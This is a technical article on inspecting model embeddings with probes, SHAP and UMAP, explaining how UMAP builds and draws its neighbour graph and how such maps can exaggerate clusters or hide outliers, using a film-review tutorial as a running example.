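# SHAP and UMAP for inspecting model embeddings: what each can and cannot show

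## What are model embeddings, and what counts as their structure?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model produces for an input such as a sentence, an image or a sound recording. A given embedding model usually returns a list of the same length however long the input is, so each input becomes a point in a space with one axis per number. Programmers use these points for search, classification and grouping similar documents, because comparing two lists of numbers is fast. Training sets the numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one should stand for, so people who want to know what a model has learned have to work it out afterwards.

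Two popular tools for inspecting embeddings are UMAP and SHAP. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, from 2018) draws a large set of embeddings as a flat map, with one dot per input. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each of a model's input features a number for its share of the output. Both are free Python packages that take a few lines of code to run. Interpreting the results takes more care, and it helps to understand first what embeddings are.

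Sentence Transformers is a Python library that computes embeddings. Its manual page *Usage* gives an example with three sentences: one about lovely weather, one about sunshine and one about a man driving to a stadium. A model named all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts them into a table of three rows and 384 columns. Each row is one sentence's embedding, and each column is one dimension.

An embedding can come from the end of a model or from inside it. Most text models today are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass one vector per token through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each adds its output to a running total for the token. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* describes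 recording vectors at six points in every block: after each of two normalisation steps, after the attention component, after the feed-forward network, and after each of the two additions. LLaMa-7B, one of the models in that work, has 32 blocks, so each token produces 192 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A sentence-embedding model produces one vector per text. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has six layers, averages the token vectors and scales the average to length 1, according to Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (mirror)*, a copy of the model's description page. "The embeddings" of a model can therefore refer to quite different vectors, and a finding about one layer may not hold at another.

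### Comparing two embeddings

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points *u* and *v*:

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores how long the two vectors are and measures only the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

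Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbours. For example, the vector (1, 2) is closer to (2, 1) than to (2, 4) by Euclidean distance, at 1.41 against 2.24. It is closer to (2, 4) by cosine similarity, at 1 against 0.8, because (2, 4) points in the same direction and is just twice as long.

When every vector has length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank all pairs in the same order from most to least similar, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*). In the manual's example, the two weather sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.666, which gives a distance of about 0.82. The first weather sentence and the stadium sentence have a similarity of 0.105, which gives a distance of about 1.34. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* accordingly lists both measures as usable for models whose vectors have length 1.

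The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance matters more inside a model. ICLR Blogposts reports that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa, the vectors for the first token of a text are far longer than the rest. A few such outliers can dominate a plot based on Euclidean distance and hide any pattern in the other vectors. Cosine distance avoids this problem because it ignores vector length.

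### PCA, t-SNE and probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods for reducing embeddings to fewer dimensions. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA map plots the points along the first two directions. The map is a linear, orthogonal projection, so two points may look closer together than they are, but never farther apart. PCA's weakness is that the directions with the most variance may not show the structure that matters.

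t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, mainly tries to keep close neighbours together. It converts the distances from each point to all the others into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours and near zero for distant points. It defines probabilities in a similar way for the points on the plot, then moves those points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can. The user sets the "perplexity", which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point and is typically between 5 and 50. UMAP is a related method that starts from a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each point to the *k* points closest to it. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) summarise the usual view in *Emblaze*, which is that PCA preserves the overall layout better, while t-SNE and UMAP prioritise near neighbours and clusters.

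A probe is a small classifier trained on embeddings to test whether they carry a given piece of information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method formally. A model *f* turns an input *x* into a vector *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l*. The researcher keeps *f* fixed, collects these vectors along with labels *z* for some property, such as part of speech, and trains a second model *g* to predict *z* from the vectors. If *g* does well on examples it was not trained on, the property is recoverable from the embeddings.

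Logistic regression is a common choice for *g*. It multiplies each dimension by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The weights define one direction in the embedding space, and the classifier divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's example, can't be judged high or low without a comparison. The crudest baseline is always guessing the most common label. A better one is a probe trained on a randomised version of the same model, since even random features carry a surprising amount of usable information. Another check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the probe again on random labels, where it can succeed only by memorising. The gap between the real score and the random-label score is the probe's selectivity. Linear probes tend to be more selective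 than flexible ones, which is one reason to prefer a simple probe even when a complicated one scores higher.

### What people mean by structure

People who say that an embedding space "has structure" may mean any of several things.

The most modest claim about structure is that the points nearest to a given point resemble it in some way. Sivaraman and colleagues compared embeddings of 50,000 words from three collections of text. In the Twitter embeddings, the neighbours of a group of winemaking words were more related to recreation, such as "tastings" and "Sonoma". The researchers also interviewed nine people who work with embeddings, and looking up nearest neighbours in the full space was among their most common checks.

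A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, with a sparser region around them. ICLR Blogposts reports that in the intermediate blocks of GPT-2 and LLaMa, the outputs of attention components and those of feed-forward networks occupy separate regions, and that this separation appears under both PCA and UMAP. A claim about the distances between clusters, for example that comedies lie closer to romances than to war films, depends on the long distances in the space. A correct list of near neighbours is not enough to verify it.

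Structure can also mean a direction that represents a property. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is that high-level concepts in general correspond to directions, and that an embedding is roughly a weighted sum of them. A direction is usually a mix of many dimensions, so a property can have a clear direction without having a dimension of its own. The hypothesis is unproven, and researchers have found features that a single direction cannot represent.

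Some embedding structure is curved. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its position in the text, and these position vectors trace out something like a helix. ICLR Blogposts shows this by reducing the vectors to six PCA dimensions and plotting all fifteen pairs of dimensions. A search for clusters would miss this orderly arrangement.

### Three levels of claim

A statement about any of these can be about a picture, the vectors or the model's computation. Each kind of statement needs different evidence, and much of the trouble with UMAP and SHAP comes from using evidence for one kind to support another.

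A claim at the level of the map or chart describes what is on the page. An example is "Most of the dots in the lower half of this map are negative reviews." Anyone can check this by counting dots, but it may no longer be true if someone reruns the program with different settings.

A claim at the level of the vectors describes the embeddings in their full space, for example, "A linear boundary in the 384-dimensional space separates positive from negative reviews with 77% accuracy." A probe or a table of distances can test such a claim without a map.

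A claim about a model's computation describes how the model produces its output. For example, a researcher might claim that the model computes whether a review is favourable and that its output depends on the result. To test this, the researcher has to change the model's internal vectors (an intervention) and observe what happens to the output.

Points that are close together on a map can be far apart in the full embedding space. On one UMAP map of LLaMa vectors, ICLR Blogposts found stray points far from the main cloud. Two of them, a full stop in a recipe and a vertical bar in a different text, almost overlapped on the map. Their cosine similarity was about 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular in the full space. A map can also separate points that are close in the full space. Two of the nine people whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed worried about false clusters in maps, and a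 third pointed out that a poorly clustered map does not necessarily mean the model is bad.

The step from vectors to computation is easier to miss, because the probe's accuracy is real. But the probe is trained separately from the model, as Belinkov stresses, and a good score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. He describes an experiment in which he and two co-authors trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, so one would not expect the model to learn it, yet probes could still learn to predict it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of attempts to understand neural networks from their internals. They say high probe accuracy shows that a property can be decoded, but not that the model depends on it.

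### A worked example with film reviews

In August 2026, Machine Learning Mastery, a website for programmers, published a tutorial that applies a probe, UMAP and SHAP to the same embeddings. It is a good running example because the set-up is small, the code is public and people often draw similar conclusions.

The tutorial uses 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset, half positive and half negative, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. The embeddings come from all-minilm, which runs locally through a program called Ollama. The model is tiny, although the tutorial refers to large language models. Ollama lists it at 22.6 million parameters and notes that it can only generate embeddings. Its name and size match all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model in the Sentence Transformers manual, so each review becomes 384 numbers. The tutorial's code counts dimensions from zero, so "dimension 208" is the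 209th.

The model's developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts with a contrastive objective, which trains it to place paired texts close together and other texts farther apart. They aimed for general-purpose similarity and gave no special attention to whether a text is favourable. Ollama's settings limit the model's context to 256 tokens, so it may never receive the end of a long review.

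The author first trains a logistic-regression probe on the 800 training embeddings. Its accuracy on the 200 test reviews is 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported figures for each class imply that it got 76 of the 100 negative reviews and 77 of the 100 positive ones right. With only 200 test reviews, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the score is well above chance but not very precise. The tutorial reports no comparison with a randomised model and no random-label control.

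The author then uses UMAP to map the 800 training embeddings, with cosine distance and 30 neighbours per point. Colouring the points by sentiment reveals no clean separation, only what the author calls a "subtle sense of grouping", with mostly negative reviews in the lower half and mostly positive ones in the upper half.

Finally, the author applies SHAP to the probe, with the 384 dimensions as inputs, and charts the twenty that most affect its predictions overall for the test reviews. The author concludes from the chart that "dimension 208 is the primary signal for negative reviews", closely followed by dimension 317, and that dimension 139 is the main driver for positive ones.

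The map and the probe seem to give conflicting results, though both use all-minilm embeddings of reviews from the same sample. The probe, a classifier that can make only one straight cut, sorts about three in four new reviews correctly by sentiment. On the map, the two colours mix almost everywhere, and someone who had only the map might well conclude that the embeddings contain little information about sentiment. The first question is why the map looks so mixed when such a simple method can find that information.

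The second puzzle is what the sentence about dimension 208 means. It could describe the chart, where that dimension has the top row. It could describe the vectors, in which case negative reviews should tend to have distinctive values at that coordinate. Or it could describe all-minilm, in which case one of the model's 384 dimensions would be dedicated to representing disapproval. The tutorial presents its methods as a way to open up the black box, which suggests the last reading, but it applied SHAP to the logistic regression, not to all-minilm.

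## How does UMAP turn high-dimensional vectors into a flat map?

UMAP first builds a weighted nearest-neighbour graph of the embeddings, then draws that graph in two dimensions. With the default settings, the drawing stage uses only the graph, so anything the graph leaves out can't appear on the map.

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from topology and category theory. Readers can follow the program without that theory, because the program handles only a list of weighted links.

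### From vectors to a weighted graph

The user picks a number of neighbours, *k*, and a way of measuring distance. For each embedding, UMAP looks for the *k* closest others. Comparing every pair would be slow on a large dataset, so UMAP uses an approximate search. *GPUMAP* (2026), a paper on running UMAP on graphics processors, explains that this search works because a neighbour's neighbour is probably a neighbour too. The search sometimes misses a true neighbour, which McInnes and colleagues accept because reducing the data to two dimensions introduces errors anyway.

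In the film-review tutorial, *k* is 30 and the distance is cosine distance, so a review's neighbours are the 30 reviews whose embeddings point in the most similar direction across all 384 dimensions. UMAP does not use the sentiment labels, and if those 30 reviews mix praise and complaint, no later step will separate them. A probe can weight the dimensions to best separate the two classes, but cosine distance applies no such weighting. This explains much of why the map looks mixed even though the probe succeeds.

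UMAP next gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. For the link from point *i* to a neighbour at distance *d*, the weight is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the distance from point *i* to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. The number σ<sub>i</sub> controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. UMAP searches for the value of σ<sub>i</sub> that makes the *k* weights add up to log<sub>2</sub>(*k*), a total that McInnes and colleagues chose by experiment.

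As an illustration, take a point with four neighbours at distances 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Then ρ is 0.4, and the weights have to add up to log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 2. The nearest neighbour accounts for 1 of this, which leaves 1 for the other three. A value of σ = 0.164 gives the right total:

| Distance *d* | *d* − ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
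| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

A point in a much denser part of the space might have neighbours at 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. Its ρ is 0.04 and its σ is 0.0164, so the weights are again 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. An isolated point with neighbours at 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 also gets these weights, because subtracting ρ removes the gap between that point and everything else. The graph doesn't record the difference between these three neighbourhoods, so UMAP has discarded the density of the data before it draws anything.

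McInnes and colleagues designed UMAP to discard information about density. Their theory treats the data as evenly spread over a curved surface (the "uniform manifold" in the name). It treats any crowding as a sign that the distance scale is wrong in that region, so each point gets its own scale. McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that real data is rarely so evenly spread. Leaving out the weights wouldn't restore density, since every point has links to *k* neighbours however far away they are. The tutorial *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) covers densMAP, a variant that tries to restore some of this information.

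Because each point has its own ruler, the two ends of a link can disagree about its weight. If *a* is the weight measured from one end and *b* the weight from the other, UMAP merges them into

$$a+b-ab$$

With *a* = 0.54 and *b* = 0.30, the merged weight is about 0.68. If the second point doesn't have the first among its *k* nearest, *b* is 0 and the merged weight stays at 0.54. The formula is the one for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens, so two points are linked if either has the other among its *k* nearest. The link to a point's nearest neighbour also always keeps its full weight of 1.

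### Drawing the graph

UMAP now places one dot on the plane for each embedding. It converts the distance *d* between two dots into a similarity:

$$\frac{1}{1+a\,d^{2b}}$$

The letters *a* and *b* now stand for two constants that set the shape of the curve. UMAP derives them from the user's "minimum distance" setting by fitting the curve to a target that stays at 1 up to that distance and then decays exponentially. When both constants are 1, dots at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.5 and dots at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.1. Every pair of dots uses the same curve, so the whole map has one distance scale, whereas the graph had a separate scale for each point.

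The published method then looks for the layout whose similarities best match the weights in the graph. It measures the mismatch with a cross-entropy loss. If *v* is the merged weight for a pair (0 where there is no link) and *w* is now the similarity of the two dots on the map, the loss is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left[v\log\frac{v}{w}+(1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-w}\right]$$

Each pair contributes least when *w* equals *v*. The left-hand term shrinks as linked dots move together, so it attracts them. The right-hand term shrinks as dots move apart, so it repels them, most strongly when they have no link.

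A set of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs, almost all of them without a link. UMAP samples from these pairs instead of working through them all. In each pass over the graph, it uses each link with a probability equal to the link's weight. When it uses a link, it moves the two linked dots slightly closer together, then picks a few other dots at random (five by default) and moves one of the linked dots away from each of them. The steps shrink steadily and reach zero at the end of the run. Sampling makes the method fast. McInnes and colleagues mapped 3 million word vectors in around 200 minutes, while the t-SNE program they compared it with took several days.

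### What the sampling does to the loss

In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) derived the loss that this procedure minimises on average, which differs from the published one.

The attraction is as intended, because UMAP uses each link as often as its weight requires. The trouble is with the repulsion. Two particular dots repel each other only when a random draw happens to pair them, and this becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If *m* is the number of random dots per link, *n* is the number of points and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the total weight of the links at point *i*, the average weight of the repulsion between points *i* and *j* is

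$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}\approx\frac{m\log_2 k}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the weights of a point's links usually add up to about log<sub>2</sub>(*k*), even after merging. In the published loss, the corresponding weight is 1 − *v*, which is 1 for nearly every pair.

For 10,000 points with the default *k* = 15 and *m* = 5, the repulsion has a weight of 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(15) / 10,000, or roughly 0.002, which is about 500 times weaker than in the published formula. This figure applies to a version of the program in which both dots move when they repel each other. The standard program moves only one, which halves the weight to about 0.001, but Damrich and Hamprecht found that this change made no visible difference to the character of the maps.

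Weak repulsion changes the layout's target similarities. If the repulsion has weight *r*, the best similarity for a pair with link weight *v* changes from *v* to *v*/(*v* + *r*). With *r* = 0.002, a link of weight 0.54 has a target of 0.996 and a link of weight 0.16 has a target of 0.988, so the weights barely matter. Linked pairs should be as close as possible, and unlinked pairs have a target of 0. For the 800 film reviews, with *k* = 30 and the default *m*, *r* is about 0.03 and the same two links have targets of 0.95 and 0.84. The differences between weights shrink less in a small dataset, but they still shrink a lot.

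Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on measurements of gene activity in 86,024 cells from a worm. They reversed the weights, giving each cell's farthest neighbour the largest weight and its nearest the smallest. The resulting map looked much like the original, and if anything slightly better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that UMAP's success comes from its theory of distances. The map reproduces little more than which cells are neighbours.

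They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat, two-dimensional ring, using the points' original positions as the starting layout. UMAP squeezed the ring until it was nearly a thin line. The published loss for the squeezed ring was about 70,000. A layout with every dot infinitely far from every other would have had a lower loss, about 63,000, so a program that minimised the published loss would push the dots far apart. According to Damrich and Hamprecht, an earlier group led by Jan Niklas Böhm had tried this and seen it happen. The sampling was meant as a shortcut, but the maps people like depend on its inaccuracy. Five years later, *ibUMAP* (2026) treats the gap between UMAP's stated loss and its code as an established fact.

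### How UMAP relates to t-SNE

t-SNE also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but its formulas look quite different. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning*, used the analysis of UMAP's sampling to connect the two.

t-SNE turns similarities on the map into probabilities by dividing each one by *Z*, the total over all pairs. This division creates repulsion, because linked pairs can gain a larger share of the total only if other pairs have a smaller one. Computing *Z* exactly is slow. Two well-known methods avoid the sum by training a model to tell real pairs from random ones. Noise-contrastive estimation learns *Z* along with the map, which leads to roughly the same map as t-SNE. Damrich and colleagues show that negative sampling instead amounts to fixing *Z* at the number of pairs divided by *m*, the number of random pairs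 drawn for each real one, and that UMAP is negative sampling applied to the t-SNE framework.

For 10,000 points and *m* = 5, the fixed value is about 10 million, while the total in t-SNE is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points, or 500,000 to 1 million. Linked dots must have higher similarities to offset the larger divisor, so they sit closer together. This makes UMAP's clusters tighter than t-SNE's, with more white space between them.

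Damrich and colleagues tested the explanation by writing a program that lets the user choose *Z*. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, changing *Z* alone turned a map like t-SNE's into one like UMAP's. They recommend looking at several maps along this range before trusting any one of them. I would be especially careful with compactness, since the same digits look tightly or loosely packed depending on *Z*, which has nothing to do with the digits.

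One remaining practical difference is that UMAP's repulsion between two dots grows without limit as they approach each other, so a random draw can throw a dot out of its cluster. The shrinking step size limits this. When Damrich and colleagues kept the step size constant, UMAP's clusters turned fuzzy.

### The settings

The number of neighbours, *k*, has the most influence on what the map can show, because it determines the graph. According to McInnes and colleagues, a small *k* picks up fine detail but tends to break the graph into disconnected pieces, while a large *k* captures broad features but averages out the detail. When they ran UMAP with a low *k* on points drawn at random from a solid cube, it found clumps that were only noise.

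The minimum distance sets how tightly dots can pack together. It affects the drawing but not the graph, and McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter". Raising it spreads the dots out so that they overlap less.

The choice of distance metric matters when it changes which vectors are neighbours. Because all-minilm's vectors have length 1, switching from cosine to Euclidean distance in the tutorial would change the weights of the links but, with an exact search, not which vectors are linked. Inside GPT-2 or LLaMa, where vector lengths differ widely, the two metrics can produce graphs with different links.

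The random seed fixes the random numbers that UMAP uses in the neighbour search, the choice of links and the repulsion. McInnes and colleagues say that the result differs from run to run, and *Harnessing Data Asymmetry* (2026) notes that running UMAP on several processor threads adds more randomness. Fixing the seed helps others reproduce a map, but it gives no reason to prefer that map to one from another seed. The loss also depends only on distances between dots, so a rotated or mirrored map fits equally well, and the tutorial's negative reviews could as easily have ended up in the upper half.

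McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP's approximate search and sampling can produce poor layouts for datasets with fewer than 500 points. The tutorial's dataset, with 800 reviews, is not far above that.

### The starting layout

UMAP gives the dots starting positions, then the sampling procedure improves the layout in small steps. By default, the starting positions come from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that computes coordinates directly from the graph so that strongly linked points get similar values. The dots can also start at random positions. The choice matters because the loss is non-convex, as the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) notes, so small improvements from different starting positions can end in different layouts.

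UMAP had a reputation for preserving the overall arrangement of the data better than t-SNE, and Becht and colleagues argued for this in 2019 using single-cell data. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman noticed that the comparison was flawed because the t-SNE programs had started from random positions and UMAP had not.

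Kobak and Linderman first tested both methods on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears when each started from random positions. Both produced a circle when t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps. Kobak and Linderman then ran both methods with both kinds of start on Becht and colleagues' three datasets, which contain between 320,000 and 820,000 cells. They measured how well distances on the map correlate with distances in the full space, and how well maps of random subsamples agree with the map of the whole dataset. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

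| Method and start | Distances preserved (three datasets) | Agreement between subsamples and whole |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

Changing the starting layout moves the distance scores by 0.10 to 0.30. Switching between t-SNE and UMAP, with an informative start for both, moves them by 0.11 at most, and not always in the same direction. The one large gap between the methods is in the last dataset's agreement score, where t-SNE does better. Kobak and Linderman conclude that there was no evidence that UMAP itself preserves global structure better than t-SNE. They add that newer t-SNE programs produce two-dimensional maps at least as fast as UMAP does.

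An informative start could introduce a pattern that the algorithm then merely keeps. Kobak and Berens considered this for t-SNE in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019) and found that a start from PCA led to a solution no worse than a random start did. They argued that random starts are the more likely source of false patterns, since the arrangement of the clusters then often depends on the seed. This seems right, but it also means that much of the large-scale arrangement on a good map comes from the simpler method that supplied the starting layout, while the attraction and repulsion mostly refine the neighbourhoods.

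### Parametric UMAP

Ordinary UMAP adjusts the coordinates of the dots directly. It produces a position for each embedding in the dataset, but no formula for placing new ones. Programs can fit new points into an existing map, but this takes another round of optimisation.

*Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020) keeps the graph but replaces the free coordinates with a neural network that takes an embedding as input and returns a position on the map. Training draws batches of linked pairs, computes the attraction and repulsion between the positions the network returns, and adjusts the network's weights instead of moving the dots. After training, placing a new embedding takes only one pass through the network. Glass Box UMAP uses this explicit function from embedding to position to trace a position back to individual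 embedding dimensions.

The random dots used for repulsion now come from the current batch, because the network has computed no other positions at that point. Damrich and Hamprecht also derived the effective loss for this version and found that it differs slightly but has the same weak repulsion.

Researchers disagree about how good parametric UMAP's maps are. Sainburg and colleagues report that it performs comparably to ordinary UMAP, and Damrich and colleagues found their own parametric maps of MNIST "qualitatively similar" to the ordinary ones. But in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction*, Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024) found that their parametric maps of MNIST kept the broad arrangement but showed the digits as dense clumps with blurred boundaries. Among the 3s and 8s, for example, they measured random pairs of dots as closer together, relative to near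 neighbours, than on the ordinary maps. Making the network deeper than three hidden layers helped little.

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of local detail in parametric maps to insufficient repulsion between points that are not neighbours. The switch to a parametric map harmed UMAP less than the t-SNE-like methods they tested. Their ParamRepulsor method recovers much of the lost detail by adding strong repulsion between moderately close points. Their measurements are better evidence than a comparison by eye, so a parametric map is best treated as different from the ordinary one, with its own losses of local detail.

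## What does a UMAP map distort or leave out?

Any flat map of high-dimensional points, whether made by UMAP or another program, distorts some of the distances between them. On a plane, at most three points can be equally far from one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a space of 384 dimensions can hold 385 such points. A flat map of those 385 points has to put some pairs much farther apart than others.

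The problem gets worse as the number of points grows. If *n* dots must stay at least one unit apart, each needs its own disc with a radius of one half, so together they take up an area that grows in proportion to *n*. The width of that area grows as the square root of *n*. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, use an argument of this kind to prove a bound. If *d* is the smallest distance between any two of *n* dots on a plane and *D* is the largest, then

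$$\frac{D}{d}\ge\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{2}}$$

For 385 equidistant embeddings, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points is 1 in the full space and at least 13.8 on the map. For 800 points, it is at least 20 on any map. These lower bounds are loose for small numbers of points. For four points, the bound is 1, but the best possible arrangement, a square, has a ratio of 1.41.

UMAP only has to keep linked points close together and other points apart, not preserve every distance. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies whether a map can do even that. It counts a map as successful if, for some distance *r*, all linked pairs lie closer than *r* and all unlinked pairs lie at least α*r* apart. With α = 1, anyone could recover the whole graph from the map. A smaller α allows some unlinked pairs to lie closer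 together than some linked pairs.

Suppose one point, the hub, has links to many others that have no links to one another. Their dots must all lie within *r* of the hub's dot but more than *r* from each other, and a plane has room for only five such dots.

Snoeck and colleagues prove that, for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep every neighbourhood grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of points (slightly more slowly if each point has a fixed number of links), even when there are clear clusters. So no method limited to two dimensions can keep every neighbourhood in large datasets of this kind. But "almost all graphs" means graphs picked at random, and real embeddings produce graphs with much more order. The proven minimum number of dimensions is also small for datasets of ordinary size. For 800 points with 30 links each and α = 1, the formula gives about one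 dimension, which does not rule out a perfect flat map of the film reviews, so someone has to measure how many neighbours a particular map keeps.

### Why points in many dimensions are nearly equidistant

Equidistant points may sound like a contrived case, but random vectors in many dimensions come close to it. As an illustration, fill two vectors of 384 dimensions with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared difference in any one dimension averages 2, with a variance of 8. Across all 384 dimensions, the squared distance has

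$$\text{mean}=384\times2=768,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{384\times8}\approx55$$

About two thirds of pairs are between 26.7 and 28.7 units apart. In two dimensions, the squared distance would average 4 with a standard deviation of 4, so some pairs would be very close together and others far apart.

Each point's nearest neighbours are only slightly closer than the other points. Among 800 such vectors, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 25 units away, its thirtieth is about 26 away and the average point is 27.7 away. UMAP rescales the differences between 25 and 26 into weights that run from 1 down to nearly 0, and the map doesn't show how small those differences were.

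The dimensions of a trained model's embeddings are usually correlated, so the distances between embeddings vary more than the distances between points of independent noise. How much more depends on the model and the texts, and a histogram of the distances would show it.

### False separation

A map shows false separation when it puts a wide gap between groups that overlap or barely differ in the full space. The best theoretical work on this concerns t-SNE. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

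$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average over all points is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that are hardly separate.

Their main theorem covers any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, such a dataset has an "impostor" whose silhouette score is ε times the original's, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A possible map is a layout that no tiny movement of the dots would improve, which is where t-SNE's optimisation should end up. A perfectly clustered map, with a silhouette score of 1, can therefore come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

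The proof depends on a simple property of t-SNE. Its probability that point *i* has point *j* as a neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose two clusters have a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Each point's silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 (about 10.05) and √109 (about 10.44) and lowers the score to about 0.04, but t-SNE would draw the same map.

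Bergam and colleagues built an impostor version of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were far less separate than the real ones, but its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original map. The impostor kept the order of every cell's neighbours, so the map would have misled someone judging how different the groups are, but not someone using it only to see which cells are most alike.

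The proof shows only what can happen, and the exact impostor may need as many as *n* − 1 dimensions. For 800 points that is 799, more than all-minilm has. But something similar does happen in fewer dimensions, because independent noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the distances became nearly equal, but the t-SNE maps still showed two clear clusters. Those clusters were real, since the points came from two sources. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the property that exaggerates weak clusters also helps t-SNE find groups hidden in noise.

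They also prove the converse, that nearly identical datasets can have completely different maps. They started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE maps.

### Outliers and central points

An outlier far from everything else can look ordinary on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the width of those points. They prove that this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on a t-SNE map of a large dataset, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it rarely passed 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, whereas PCA mostly kept them apart.

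A point in the middle of the data can distort the map more, because in many dimensions the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other. In the 384-dimensional illustration, a central point has an average squared distance of 384 to the other points, compared with 768 between two ordinary points. It therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of them, and t-SNE pulls them all towards it. When one such "poison point" was added to 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the clusters disappeared from the map.

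Bergam and colleagues repeated the test with embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles from RoBERTa, a language model. Adding 220 poison points could halve the map's silhouette score for the five news topics, while adding 1,100 distant outliers didn't harm it. The researchers placed the poison points deliberately and do not show that ordinary text collections contain such points.

### How much of this applies to UMAP

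Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the same kinds of data, though they prove nothing about it. UMAP's map of the impostor cells looked much like its map of the real ones, though the clusters moved. Its maps of the nearly equidistant points were also extremely unstable. A single poison point disrupted UMAP's map less than t-SNE's, but several could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

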